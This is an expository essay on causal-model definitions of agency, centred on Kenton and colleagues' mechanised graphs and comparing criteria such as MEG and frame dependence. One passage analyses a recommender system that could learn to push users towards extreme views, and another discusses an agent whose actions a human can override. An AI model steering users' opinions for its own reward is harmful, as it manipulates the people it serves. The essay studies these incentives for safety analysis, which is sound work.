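Kenton and colleagues regard the first assumption as the most restrictive and give two examples that break it. In the first, a human and a robot share one utility. The human knows her own preferences, but the robot can learn about them only by watching her. Each makes two decisions, and the procedure assigns all four to a single agent. In the second example, the first agent's choice affects only the second agent's utility, while the second agent's choice affects both utilities. The first agent could influence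 its own utility only by adopting a rule to which the second agent responds, and the procedure labels the first agent's choice a chance variable. Kenton and colleagues think that Algorithm 1 produces the correct mechanised graph in both examples and that the mistake occurs in Algorithm 2.

The second assumption also seems demanding, since hardly anyone maximises expected utility after every possible change. MacDermott and colleagues say in their later forum post that refined versions of these tests are necessary and sufficient only for ideal game-theoretic players. For other systems, they claim only that a mechanism that adapts to another may belong to a decision.

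### Translating back

Algorithm 3 goes in the opposite direction, from an influence diagram to a graph with mechanisms. It gives each variable a mechanism, then uses Koller and Milch's test for strategic relevance to work out from the diagram which mechanisms could affect each agent's best rule. Kenton and colleagues apply the test to chance variables and utilities as well as decisions. In the patio example, a mechanism edge runs from Bob's rule to Alice's, so the dependence between them is part of the causal model instead of a separate graph. The algorithm marks an edge as terminal if it comes from one of the agent's utilities and a path leads from the decision to that utility without passing through another of the agent's utilities.

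Under the same five assumptions, Theorem 2 proves that applying Algorithm 3 and then Algorithm 2 to an influence diagram returns the original diagram. Theorem 3 covers the round trip that starts from a mechanised graph and applies Algorithm 2 and then Algorithm 3. This returns the original graph only if the graph comes from a system that meets the five assumptions and every mechanism with an incoming edge also has an incoming terminal edge. Otherwise the influence diagram can lose information, because it cannot represent a mechanism edge that points to something other than a decision.

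### Applying the procedure

Kenton and colleagues work out their examples by reasoning about what the experiments would show, without putting a mouse on ice or intervening on a running computer system. A commenter on their forum post thought this fit poorly with the paper's language about "empirical data" and "real systems". One author replied that running an algorithm to list all the agents in one's environment isn't possible, at least not yet. For that author, the main value is that somebody could run the experiment in principle, which helps settle what a diagram means.

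The simplest example has no agents. X causes Y and Y causes Z, and changing how one variable works never changes how another works. Algorithm 1 finds no mechanism edges, so Algorithm 2 labels nothing and returns an ordinary causal graph.

The same would happen with the wired launcher, whose rule doesn't change when somebody jams the needle. The pilot's rule changes once she hears about the needle, so her model has a mechanism edge from M(Gauge) to M(Launch). It also has a terminal edge from the mechanism of her payoff. The procedure uses that edge to identify launching as a decision and her payoff as its goal, so nobody has to mark Launch as a decision node in advance.

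Many other causal methods assume independent mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this assumption fails for an agent's decision rule and for any mechanism the rule responds to. They expect this to cause problems with sociological data, for example, and hope that Algorithm 1 could identify which mechanisms are safe to treat as independent.

#### An actor and a critic

In the next two examples, a hand-drawn diagram was misleading. The first is a common design in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. It has two components: a critic, which estimates the reward for each possible action, and an actor, which chooses an action. The action affects the state of the environment, which determines the reward. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's utility is the negative squared difference between that estimate and the actual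 reward.

Suppose two actions earn 5 and 8. The critic estimates 5 and 8, and the actor takes the second action. The environment then changes so that the second action earns only 3. The critic's estimate of 8 now has a squared error of (3 − 8)² = 25, so the critic lowers it to 3, and the actor switches to the first action. But if an experimenter holds the critic's estimates at 5 and 8, the actor keeps taking the second action however the environment changes. So there is a mechanism edge from the state to the critic and another from the critic to the actor, but none directly from the state to the actor. The terminal edges form two separate groups, so Algorithm 2 finds two agents.

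In 2019, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used this design to raise a doubt about influence diagrams. It seems reasonable to treat only the critic as an agent and the actor as an ordinary variable. In that diagram, no path from the critic's estimate to its utility passes through the state or the reward. Standard methods for reading an agent's incentives from a diagram would then imply that the system isn't trying to influence either, even though it is built to get reward.

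Kenton and colleagues say that the mistake was to leave out one of the agents. Correcting the diagram doesn't immediately give the right answer, because the standard methods apply only to single agents. They say that a version for several agents still has to be developed, and that it should capture the joint influence of the actor and critic. They also give a coarser diagram, with fewer variables and only one agent, in which the expected incentive does appear. A commenter on the forum post argued that a single agent is the better model anyway, with the critic as part of the actor's decision rule.

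#### A recommender and its users

The second misleading diagram concerns systems that recommend content. Such a system might learn to push users towards extreme views if this makes their clicks easier to predict. In an earlier paper, Everitt, who also worked on *Discovering Agents*, and his colleagues proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing them. Their diagram has no path from the user's later opinions to the system's utility, and they judged the design safe in this respect.

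Whether this is right depends on where the predictions come from. Suppose angry posts make users more extreme, and extreme users click more. If the designers fit their model to past clicks, the model might predict 6 clicks for an angry post and 4 for ordinary news, so the system recommends angry posts. If users' opinions had not shifted, angry posts might have received only 3 clicks in the past data, and the system would have recommended news. Its policy therefore responds to how users' opinions change.

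In the mechanised graph, an edge runs from the mechanism of the later opinions to the mechanism of predicted clicks, and another runs from that mechanism to the system's policy. The first edge is not terminal, because predicted clicks have no children to cut off and their mechanism keeps responding to the users. Algorithm 2 therefore doesn't wrongly label predicted clicks a decision. But it also discards this edge when it draws the influence diagram, and Theorem 3 has to exclude this loss of information.

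If the designers get their predictions in some other way, which Kenton and colleagues think was the intended setup in the earlier paper, the first edge disappears and the original conclusion still holds. The influence diagram is the same in both cases. Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is safe to read incentives from an influence diagram only if no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming edges.

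#### Actions that a human can override

A smaller confusion concerns an agent whose actions a human can override. An earlier diagram by Langlois and Everitt included the agent's policy as a decision, with an information arrow into it from the override, which could suggest that the agent sees whether the human has stepped in before it acts. In the mechanised version, the arrow runs from the override's mechanism to the agent's decision rule. The agent can account for how often and in what way the human steps in, but it doesn't know what the human will do on a particular occasion.

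### Mechanised games

The idea of adding mechanisms to a diagram of agents comes from Hammond and colleagues, whose work Kenton and colleagues cite as forthcoming. In their mechanised games, decisions and utilities are labelled from the start. Each decision rule depends on other mechanisms through a "rationality relation", which lists the rules an agent might adopt given those mechanisms. The relation can require a best response, but it can also allow an agent to settle for something good enough or act at random. Kenton and colleagues remove the labels and try to recover them by experiment.

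A mechanised game is useful to someone who already knows who the agents are and wants to predict how they will adapt. Hammond and colleagues use one to model the UK home insurance market, where firms charged new customers less than existing ones. The regulator proposed banning this and expected customers to be better off. The model has two firms and one customer, with numbers based on data from 2013 to 2018. Providing a policy costs a firm £206, a customer values it at £296, and switching firms costs a customer £38 in time and trouble. About 28% of customers never switch.

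Before the ban, the firms in the model charge new customers £206 and existing ones £244, the most they can charge existing customers without losing those willing to switch. The firms know about the ban before they set their prices, so it is an intervention on the mechanisms. With 60% of customers starting at the first firm, that firm now charges everyone £288 and the second charges everyone £250. Customers are about £29 worse off on average, because the firms earn more from those who never leave than they would by competing for the rest. If the regulator also removes the cost of switching, both firms charge £224 and customers are £20 better off than before the ban. Hammond and colleagues stress that the model is highly simplified. The example still shows how much the ban's predicted effect depends on letting the firms' pricing rules respond.

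A firm might also hear about a change that its rival has missed. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* extends mechanised games to interventions that only some of the agents can see. It defines four basic types of intervention and proves that every valid causal intervention is equivalent to a combination of them. A modeller can therefore represent a change that only one firm knows about without giving each agent a separate diagram.

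### How well an agent adapts

The two tests give yes-or-no answers, but adaptation comes in degrees. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it does afterwards, and how wide a range of changes it can handle. They cite Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve thicker fur. What counts as an agent depends on the timescale and on whether the system includes a thermostat's designers or a program's training process.

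One measure of how well a system adapts is its regret, the difference between the best result it could have got and the result it got. If the cheese moves to the left and the mouse still goes right, its chance of success is 30% when it could have been 70%, so its regret is 0.4.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) states a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents whose utility is known and who learn of each intervention before choosing a policy. If such an agent has low regret under every intervention on a single variable, its policies determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility. The approximation becomes exact as regret falls to zero. The theorem holds for almost all influence diagrams that meet certain technical conditions.

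Suppose a doctor chooses between two treatments and wants to cure as many patients as possible. An experimenter can set the second treatment's cure rate. She raises it from 0, telling the doctor each new value, until the doctor switches from the first treatment to the second. If the doctor never makes a mistake and switches at 0.6, the first treatment must cure 60% of patients. If the doctor's regret can be as high as 0.05, the true rate is between 0.55 and 0.65. The experimenter has learned about the first treatment's cure rate from the doctor's choices, without testing the treatment.

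This connects the behavioural definition of an agent with Wentworth's, in which an action depends on a model. A system that adapts well enough to enough changes behaves as if it had a causal model, and an experimenter can work out that model. The range of changes matters. For example, the mouse's choice depends only on the sign of (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so an experimenter who varies q alone can find out whether p is above or below 0.5, but not its exact value.

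Later work has made this kind of adaptation part of the definition of an agent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies, and calls it robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every intervention. In one example, a system answers questions about the weather using sensor reports. If the wind measurements change so that a report of "no wind" is no longer reliable, a robustly capable system stops repeating it and relies on the other measurements or on how often it is windy.

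*General agents contain world models* (2025) is more cautious about what Richens and Everitt's theorem explains, arguing that assuming low regret under interventions amounts to assuming that the agent already has a causal model. The objection seems fair for the doctor, who can only switch at the right point if she already has a good idea of how well the first treatment works. The experiment recovers that knowledge from her choices but doesn't explain how she got it.

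## Choosing the variables, the interventions and the limits of the system

The procedure identified the mouse's decision because the modeller had included the cheese among the variables, made large enough changes to the cheese and the ice, and let the mouse learn about those changes. Kenton and colleagues leave these choices to the modeller. A bad choice can cause the procedure to miss a decision or classify a piece of metal as an agent, even if the modeller carries out every later step correctly.

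### Where the system ends

A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is below 20°C and off when it is above. Suppose somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room. On a cold day the thermostat switches it on and leaves it on as the room gets colder. The thermostat's rule hasn't changed, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But if the designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a thermostat that switches on above 20°C. The thermostat together with its design process does adapt, so that larger system counts as an agent.

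Kenton and colleagues treat programs that learn from rewards in the same way. Suppose a program learns to go left because the cheese is always on the left, and its designers then freeze what it has learned. If somebody moves the cheese to the right, the program still goes left, but it would go right if the designers trained it again. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but usually not the frozen policy. They admit that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they think it is an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

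The two answers about the thermostat come from different experiments on the same variables. The experimenter finds a mechanism edge from the heater to the thermostat if she tells the designers about the heater before they choose the wiring, but not if she changes the heater after the thermostat has left the factory. A modeller who doesn't specify which experiment she means can defend either answer. When a rule changes only after somebody rebuilds the system, at least part of the agency lies with whoever rebuilds it.

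A reader of the forum post about *Discovering Agents* asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant fights out of a desire to save its queen. One author replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, and that the same is true of the ant. The author was also interested in "proper agents", which can adapt without anything remaking them, but had not fully developed their ideas about them. Another commenter objected that most people think of agents as physical systems, and that a thermostat plus its design history is an odd physical system. The objection seems fair about the word "agent", but it doesn't affect the experiments' results.

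Adaptation that happens while a system is running is harder to classify. One commenter compares three frozen policies: one that always goes left, one that sees the cheese and goes towards it, and a language model in a simulated world that detects that gravity has weakened and changes how it moves. The commenter would count the last two as agents.

Kenton and colleagues' tests don't classify the cheese-following mouse's choice as a decision, whether or not the graph includes the cheese's location. If the location is a variable that the policy takes as input, the rule is "go to the cheese", and moving the cheese doesn't change that rule, so no mechanism edge appears. If the graph leaves the location out, moving the cheese changes how often the mouse goes right, so a mechanism edge does appear. But with its policy frozen, the mouse would follow the cheese even on ice that made its choice irrelevant,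 so the edge isn't terminal, as a decision requires.

The verdict on the language model depends on what counts as its rule, even though the model behaves the same way under either definition. The rule stays the same when gravity changes if it is defined as the whole function from everything the model has read to its next movement, but it changes if it is defined as only how the model moves once it has detected the gravity.

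An author replied to a similar worry by pointing to an appendix that derives the mechanisms from repeated play. Suppose a gambler chooses between two slot machines on each of two days. The payout mechanism affects what she wins on the first day, which affects her rule for choosing on the second. The modeller leaves out the first day's choice and winnings, which turns this path into a direct edge from the payout mechanism to the second day's rule. The modeller then merges the two days, so that changing a mechanism means changing it on both days and observing it means observing it on the second day. The result is an ordinary mechanised graph with the gambler's choice as the decision and her winnings as the utility.

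This works if people change their rules only between rounds. A commenter objects that someone who can reflect may change her rule in response to a single event. An object-level variable would then affect a mechanism, and Algorithm 1 would stop with an error. The modeller can divide the situation into shorter rounds, but the procedure doesn't determine how short they should be.

### Which variables are in the graph

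If a graph leaves out a utility but includes its parents, the procedure labels the parents as utilities. If it leaves out a decision but includes its children, the procedure labels the children as decisions. In the mouse example, D is the mouse's choice, X its position and U whether it gets the cheese:

| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| D, X and U | D | U |
| D and U | D | U |
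| D and X | D | X |
| X and U | X | U |
| D only | none | none |

If the model leaves out U, the mouse seems to want to be in the right-hand square. If it leaves out D, the mouse seems to choose its position directly, because it ends up on the right 75% of the time when the cheese is usually there, and only 25% of the time when the cheese moves to the left. If the model contains only D, it has no other variable whose mechanism the choice could respond to, so D no longer appears to be a decision.

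A modeller who finds no agent may have left out the goal and the variables that lead to it. One warning sign is a variable that behaves very regularly but has no recorded effects. She should add some of its effects to the graph and repeat the experiment before concluding that the system contains no agent.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the same point with a model of a thermometer's blueprint, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. When the model includes all three variables, the designer chooses a blueprint to get correct readings. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the decision is the thermometer itself. If the modeller leaves out the readings instead, the designer chooses the blueprint to get a particular thermometer.

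These answers don't contradict each other, because the two modellers use "the thermometer's mechanism" to mean different things. In the full graph, it is the way a factory turns blueprints into thermometers. In the graph without a blueprint, it is the overall probability of getting each kind of thermometer, which reflects the designer's choice.

Kenton and colleagues also advise modellers to specify how to measure and set every variable and mechanism. A variable's values should cover all cases without overlapping, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. For example, "the gauge reads full" and "the gauge reads empty" shouldn't be separate variables, because nobody could set both to true.

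A commenter argues that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and its only trace is the behaviour of its variable. The requirement to set every mechanism already excludes such mechanisms, but it also means the procedure can't be applied to many systems that people would like to study.

Another commenter imagines describing a computer game by the colour of every block. A character in the game moves, so no block stays part of the character, and the commenter guesses that the procedure would label everything an agent. The modeller needs more abstract variables, such as the character's position, to get useful labels. But she may have to recognise the character before she can define those variables, even though the procedure was meant to identify the agent.

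*But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, a forum post that explains a 2017 paper by Rubenstein, offers a test for abstract variables. A variable is a good choice if setting it to a given value has the same effect however this is done at a lower level. Suppose a mission succeeds if a mechanic fills the tank with fuel but fails if he fills it with water. "Tank = full" then has no single effect on the mission, so the modeller should replace it with a variable for the amount of fuel.

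*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* takes the opposite view. Its example is a researcher who claims that one component of a language model causes the model to be truthful. It isn't clear where truthfulness begins and ends, or what intervention would set it. According to the post, researchers can only check whether such a causal model matches their expectations.

The tank example shows that some choices of variable are worse than others for reasons other than taste. But all three thermometer graphs could pass the test, and they label different variables as decisions. So the choice is partly subjective, though less so than the second post suggests.

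### Changes that the system can learn about

A system can't adapt to a change it can't detect. Kenton and colleagues suggest using repeated trials to make "awareness" concrete. The experimenter changes the cheese's usual location in every trial, waits until the mouse's behaviour has settled, and then measures its rule. If she moves the cheese in a single trial, she has only intervened on the object-level variable. The mouse goes right as usual, and she hasn't tested whether it can adapt.

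She can also stop too early. If the mouse went right in 90% of the early trials and 60% of the latest ones, it is probably still learning and hasn't settled on its final rule. Kenton and colleagues note that measuring the rule exactly would take infinitely many trials. Their model contains only the settled rules, and one commenter says that leaving out learning is one of the main obstacles to using it on real systems.

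An experimenter learns nothing from a change, even one that everybody knows about, if the best action stays the same. Suppose a café can sell a sandwich for £4 or £5. It would take £400 from 100 customers at £4 or £350 from 70 customers at £5, so it charges £4. If customers become more sensitive to price and only 60 would pay £5, £4 is still the better price. If 90 would pay £5, the café would take £450 at that price, so it would charge £5. An experimenter who only makes customers more price-sensitive will see the price stay at £4 and may conclude that nobody is setting it on purpose.

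She therefore needs a guess about the goal to know whether a change is large enough and in the right direction. If the café keeps charging £4 when 90 people would pay £5, she has evidence that it isn't maximising its takings. It may still be maximising its number of customers, because £4 still attracts the most customers. So a failure to respond is evidence only against the particular goal she guessed.

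Some interventions disable the system they are meant to test. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) discusses the Watt governor, which regulates steam engines. It has two balls on arms that spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a valve lets in less steam. When somebody connects another loom, the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve lets in more steam.

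Suppose an experimenter fixes the engine's speed and then connects another loom. The governor's arms and the valve don't move, because the load affects the valve only through the engine's speed. The experiment shows that the load has no direct effect on the valve, but it doesn't show whether the governor regulates anything. To test that, the experimenter has to let the engine's speed vary.

The governor's goal is also easy to misidentify. Weinberger thinks it is better to describe the governor as matching the supply of steam to demand than, as people usually do, as keeping the engine at a constant speed, because the speed changes slightly with the load. The governor isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it would go on moving its arms as before if somebody reversed the valve.

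### Responses that are not decisions

Kenton and colleagues can't assume that all mechanisms are independent, because an agent's rule has to respond to other mechanisms. They make the weaker assumption that only the mechanisms of decisions have incoming terminal edges. Other mechanisms may still respond to each other through edges that aren't terminal.

The tests for terminal edges exclude most ordinary physical responses. Suppose a door blows open and hits a wall. A hard wall puts more force on the hinge than a padded one, and the extra force loosens the hinge, so the door swings further in the same wind. The door's mechanism therefore responds to the mechanism of the force. The force has no children in the graph, so the edge passes the test of whether the force matters in itself.

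The other test is whether the response stops when the door no longer affects the force. The experimenter removes the wall and hits the hinge with a hammer, hard or gently, regardless of how far the door swings. Hard blows still loosen the hinge, so the response continues and the edge isn't terminal. The procedure correctly treats the door's position as a chance variable.

Metal fatigue can cause a false positive. Suppose the door hangs on a bracket that weakens only when the load on it varies. On a rigid mounting, the load is 0 when the door is shut and 10 when it is open, so the metal cracks after many gusts and the door opens even in light winds. On a flexible mounting, the load varies only between 4 and 6, so the metal survives and the door opens only in strong winds. The mechanism therefore responds to how the load depends on the door's position.

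The load has no children either. To stop the door affecting the load, the experimenter holds the load at 0 and then at 10. A constant load causes no fatigue, so the door behaves the same way both times. The edge passes both tests, so the procedure labels the door's position a decision and the load its utility.

More experiments can reveal the mistake. Suppose the experimenter makes the load jump between 0 and 10 at random, whatever the door does. The metal now cracks even though the door has no effect on the load. The response continues, so the edge isn't terminal.

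She can also build a mounting on which the load is 10 when the door is shut and 0 when it is open. The load still changes by 10 with every swing, so the metal cracks and the door again opens more often. Opening more often raised the average load on the original mounting but lowers it on this one, so neither a preference for a high load nor a preference for a low load explains both results.

This check also works for the variable from earlier that takes action 1 only when its action makes no difference. Otherwise it takes action 0, whether that leads to outcome 0 or outcome 1. The random-load check would miss this variable, because the variable ignores every outcome it can't affect.

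Kenton and colleagues' assumption excludes the door and this variable. A modeller who relies on it needs an independent reason to believe that her system contains nothing similar. If the procedure labels something a decision and she can't think of any way for the thing to learn about its effects, she should look for a physical explanation first.

### Other criteria on the same cases

Other definitions of agency don't require anyone to change the system's surroundings. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a "device" by the output it gives for each input, and an "agent" by the function it optimises. The paper uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from behaviour alone, the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device, and illustrates this with an object moving around a small grid.

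In a simplified version with made-up numbers, a mouse makes ten left-or-right turns in a maze with four places it might be trying to reach, each of which determines all ten turns. If the mouse is a device, all 2^10 = 1,024 sequences of turns are equally likely, and if it is an agent, each of the four goals is equally likely. A sequence that leads to one of these places therefore has probability 1/1,024 if the mouse is a device and 1/4 if it is an agent, so observing it favours the agent hypothesis by 256 to 1.

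Suppose there is only one turn, with two of the four places on each side. The mouse goes right with probability 1/2 under both hypotheses, so its choice doesn't help distinguish between them. This is Kenton and colleagues' objection that very simple behaviour cannot be compressed. Their other objection, about a rock that happens to fit a pipe, also applies because the calculation uses only what a system actually does.

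Flint (2020), whom Kenton and colleagues quote, defines an optimising system as one that moves towards a few target states. This definition fits a thermostat and its room, but it also fits a bath with the tap running and the drain open, which Weinberger uses as an example of a system that resists being moved away from equilibrium. If 12 litres flow in per minute, and 0.6 litres flow out per minute for every centimetre of depth, the water settles at 20 cm whether it starts at 5 cm or 40 cm.

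Flint is defining optimising systems, so including the bath isn't necessarily a mistake. But finding agents requires a further condition. Flint proposes redirectability, meaning that somebody can change the system's target. Kenton and colleagues doubt that this would identify decisions, because intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome. In the bath, for example, turning the tap or widening the drain changes the final depth.

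MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. They object that Kenton and colleagues' approach is binary and requires somebody to label the mechanisms by hand. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is based on how well the hypothesis that a system pursues a goal predicts its behaviour. For a single decision D with n possible actions, it is:

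MEG = max over r of E[log r(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n)]

The average E is over the system's actual behaviour, and the logarithms are natural. Each r is a prediction of how something pursuing the goal would act. MacDermott and colleagues get these predictions by finding the most random policy that achieves each possible level of success, so a system can score well without being perfect. If there are several decisions, they add up the terms for each one.

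In their example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives going towards the cheese a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

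A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score, but they leave this out for simplicity. Multiplying the utility by any nonzero number doesn't change the score, and the score is 0 when the decision can't affect the utility.

The measure doesn't distinguish planning from a fixed habit when there is nothing to observe. The mouse on ice that always goes right scores 0.69, even if it goes right only because it can't turn left. Giving the mouse something to observe helps, since a mouse that always goes right scores 0 when the cheese is equally often on each side.

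Applying the four criteria to the same cases gives these results:

| Case | Adapts to changed consequences | Shorter description by a goal | Moves towards a target | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat without its designers | no | depends on the prior, since its rule and its goal are both short | yes, with the room | maximal |
| Rock that happens to fit a pipe | no | possibly | no | maximal, if its size counts as a decision |
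| Frozen policy that follows visible cheese | no | yes, after enough turns | yes | maximal |

The thermostat keeps its maximal MEG score after somebody turns the heater into a cooler, because it now does the wrong thing as reliably as it did the right thing before. So the behavioural criteria are enough to predict a system in its usual surroundings, but finding out what it would do if its actions had different effects requires an experiment like Kenton and colleagues'.

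### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on choices like these. They start from a definition with four conditions. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They call the choices needed to check these conditions a reference frame, and argue that all four depend on it:

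- A person using a stick could be one system that includes the stick, or one that excludes it.
- To determine whether a system is the source of its actions, one needs to choose causal variables. Here Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues' own remark that their results depend on this choice.
- A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C. More generally, a reward that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour, so some further principle has to determine which goals are meaningful.
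- A fixed rule from inputs to actions is adaptive if every change of output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

The last point describes the dispute about the frozen language model. Either side can be right depending on the frame, which suggests that they agree about the model and disagree only about what to call adaptation.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that someone has to choose one. They don't formally define a frame or offer a proof, and they describe their argument as purely philosophical. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of treating systems as agents when this is useful. If some frames give better predictions than others, the choice isn't arbitrary in the ordinary sense. The forum post *a phylogeny of agents* takes roughly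 this position. It agrees that an observer's choices determine what agency she sees, but denies that those choices are arbitrary preferences.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame dependence makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing and holds that genuine agency occurs only in systems capable of the highest. But it defines these systems by how they take in information from their environment, so somebody still has to determine where the system ends and the environment begins.

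The objection also seems too strong. A train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but it is objective once one has chosen where to measure from. In the same way, the results of Kenton and colleagues' experiments are objective once the modeller has chosen the variables, the interventions and the limits of the system.

The comparison with speed would be more convincing if we had a rule for translating between frames of agency, as we do for speeds. We have one result of this kind, for the actor and the critic. Kenton and colleagues found two agents in the detailed graph and suggested that a coarser graph would contain one. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proves that a coarser model with a single agent, whose utility is the reward, is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. The number of agents depends on the frame here, but neither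 modeller has made a mistake, and both can derive the single-agent model from the detailed one.

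## Building an agent from parts that are not agents

The derivation that turns the actor and the critic into a single agent starts from a model that already contains two agents, but a full reduction has to start from a model with none. John Wentworth calls this the reductive agency problem in *Formulating Reductive Agency in Causal Models* (johnswentworth, 2020). Some causal graphs have clouds, which let a variable take a causal model as its input. He asks how to build such a graph from only ordinary variables and arrows.

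His first answer is that nobody can. An arrow makes one variable an input to another, so adding arrows never makes the model itself an input. His second answer is that an ordinary model might turn into one with a cloud when someone describes it in less detail, much as a gas has a temperature although no single molecule does.

### Causal abstraction

A causal abstraction is a map from a detailed causal model to a simpler one that preserves the answers to a stated set of queries. The map translates states of the detailed model into states of the simple one, and interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the simple one. Under the condition in Rubenstein and colleagues' 2017 paper, for every intervention those queries involve, intervening on the detailed model and then translating the outcome must give the same result as translating the intervention and then applying it to the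 simple model.

An example in *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* concerns two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, which add up to total cholesterol. With made-up numbers, suppose that a patient's score for heart disease is LDL minus HDL, and that her score for some other disease is a tenth of the total:

| Intervention | Total | Heart disease score | Other disease score |
|---|---|---|---|
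| LDL = 150, HDL = 50 | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| LDL = 100, HDL = 100 | 200 | 0 | 20 |

Both interventions translate into do(Total = 200). For the other disease, a simple model with the equation "score := Total / 10" gives 20 by either route, so the abstraction works. It fails for heart disease because no equation can turn the same total into both 100 and 0.

Removing queries can repair the abstraction. Suppose the only available drug keeps LDL at three times HDL. The second intervention is then impossible, the heart disease score is always half the total, and total cholesterol becomes a good variable. An abstraction is therefore valid only relative to a set of queries, and a modeller who can choose the set freely can make a poor abstraction look good. Beckers and Halpern (2019) gave stricter definitions, partly to limit this freedom. Under one definition, the map between states determines which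 interventions correspond to each other, so the modeller can't pair them up as she likes.

For agents, the queries must include changes to the model inside the cloud. An edit to a line of M at the higher level can change any variable that reads M, so Wentworth requires the lower-level model to have ordinary interventions that correspond to such edits and have the same effects.

### A detector for missing arrows

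Wentworth's example of a cloud made from ordinary parts is an outlier detector. With made-up numbers, suppose five instruments measure a hidden quantity X, which is about 10, with errors of a few hundredths. The detector turns on if any reading differs from the median by more than 1. Typical readings are 9.97, 9.99, 10.01, 10.02 and 10.03, so the detector almost never turns on by itself.

If somebody forces the third reading to 15, the detector comes on. Forcing a reading cuts the arrow from X to that reading. At a higher level, we can therefore describe the detector as a variable that takes the causal graph as its input and comes on when an arrow is missing. It resembles Count, the variable that equals the number of arrows in a model, except that the detector's equation doesn't contain a model. Its actual inputs are five numbers, which carry information about the graph because a reading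 rarely strays from the others unless somebody has interfered with it.

The two descriptions agree about some interventions and disagree about others:

| Intervention | Missing arrows | Higher level predicts | Lower level gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | off | off |
| X fixed at 15 | 0 | off | off |
| Third reading fixed at 15 | 1 | on | on |
| Third reading fixed at 10.05 | 1 | on | off |
| All five readings fixed at 15 | 5 | on | off |

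Fixing X at 15 moves all the readings together and removes no arrow from X, so both levels predict that the detector stays off. Forcing a reading to 10.05 removes the arrow from X to that reading, but the reading looks normal, so the abstraction doesn't support this query. It also doesn't support fixing all five readings at the same value. It does support interventions that leave at least one reading alone and force another to a value well away from X. If a reading is forced to a random number between 0 and 20, the detector comes on about nine times in ten, so the higher-level description is only approximately right.

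In a strange loop, a variable responds to a model of its own effects. The detector isn't yet a strange loop, because it responds to the part of the model that describes the instruments and has no effect on them. Connecting the detector to an alarm bell gives it an effect but doesn't create a loop. If somebody connects it to a water valve instead, it still comes on under the same conditions. Wentworth also says that the detector isn't a strange loop, and presents it only as proof that an ordinary model can abstract into one with a cloud.

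### The mouse game, one episode at a time

The mouse on ice responded to changes in its own effects, because it switched sides when the cheese moved. But the model already included a decision rule that depended on the ice and the cheese. Kenton and colleagues instead derive such a dependence from repeated play, in which a program picks an option and receives a reward each round. The same steps work for the mouse.

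Suppose that the mouse plays 21 episodes. In the first 20 it goes right and left alternately, ten times each. It then compares how often each choice led to cheese and follows the more successful choice in episode 21, tossing a coin if they are tied. For each episode t, the lower-level model has the mouse's choice D_t, its position X_t and whether it gets the cheese, U_t. It also has p_t, the chance that the mouse moves the way it chose, and q_t, the chance that the cheese is on the right. One more variable, Rule, is the result of the comparison. The arrows are:

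- D_t → X_t → U_t in every episode
- p_t → X_t and q_t → U_t in every episode
- D_t → Rule and U_t → Rule in the first 20 episodes
- Rule → D_21

All the arrows run forward in time, so the graph has no cycles. No variable takes a model as input, since Rule only compares two totals.

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9 throughout, going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. Going right has the better record if its successes and the failures on the left add up to more than ten. Each of the 20 episodes adds one to this sum with probability 0.7, so the sum exceeds ten with probability 0.952 and equals ten with probability 0.031. Counting half of the ties, the mouse goes right in the last episode with probability 0.97.

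The two steps Kenton and colleagues used then turn this graph into the mechanised one. The first leaves out the choices, positions and results of the first 20 episodes, so each path from q_t or p_t to Rule becomes a direct arrow. The second merges the episodes, combining the 21 variables q_t into M(U) and the 21 variables p_t into M(X), so setting M(U) now means setting q in every episode.

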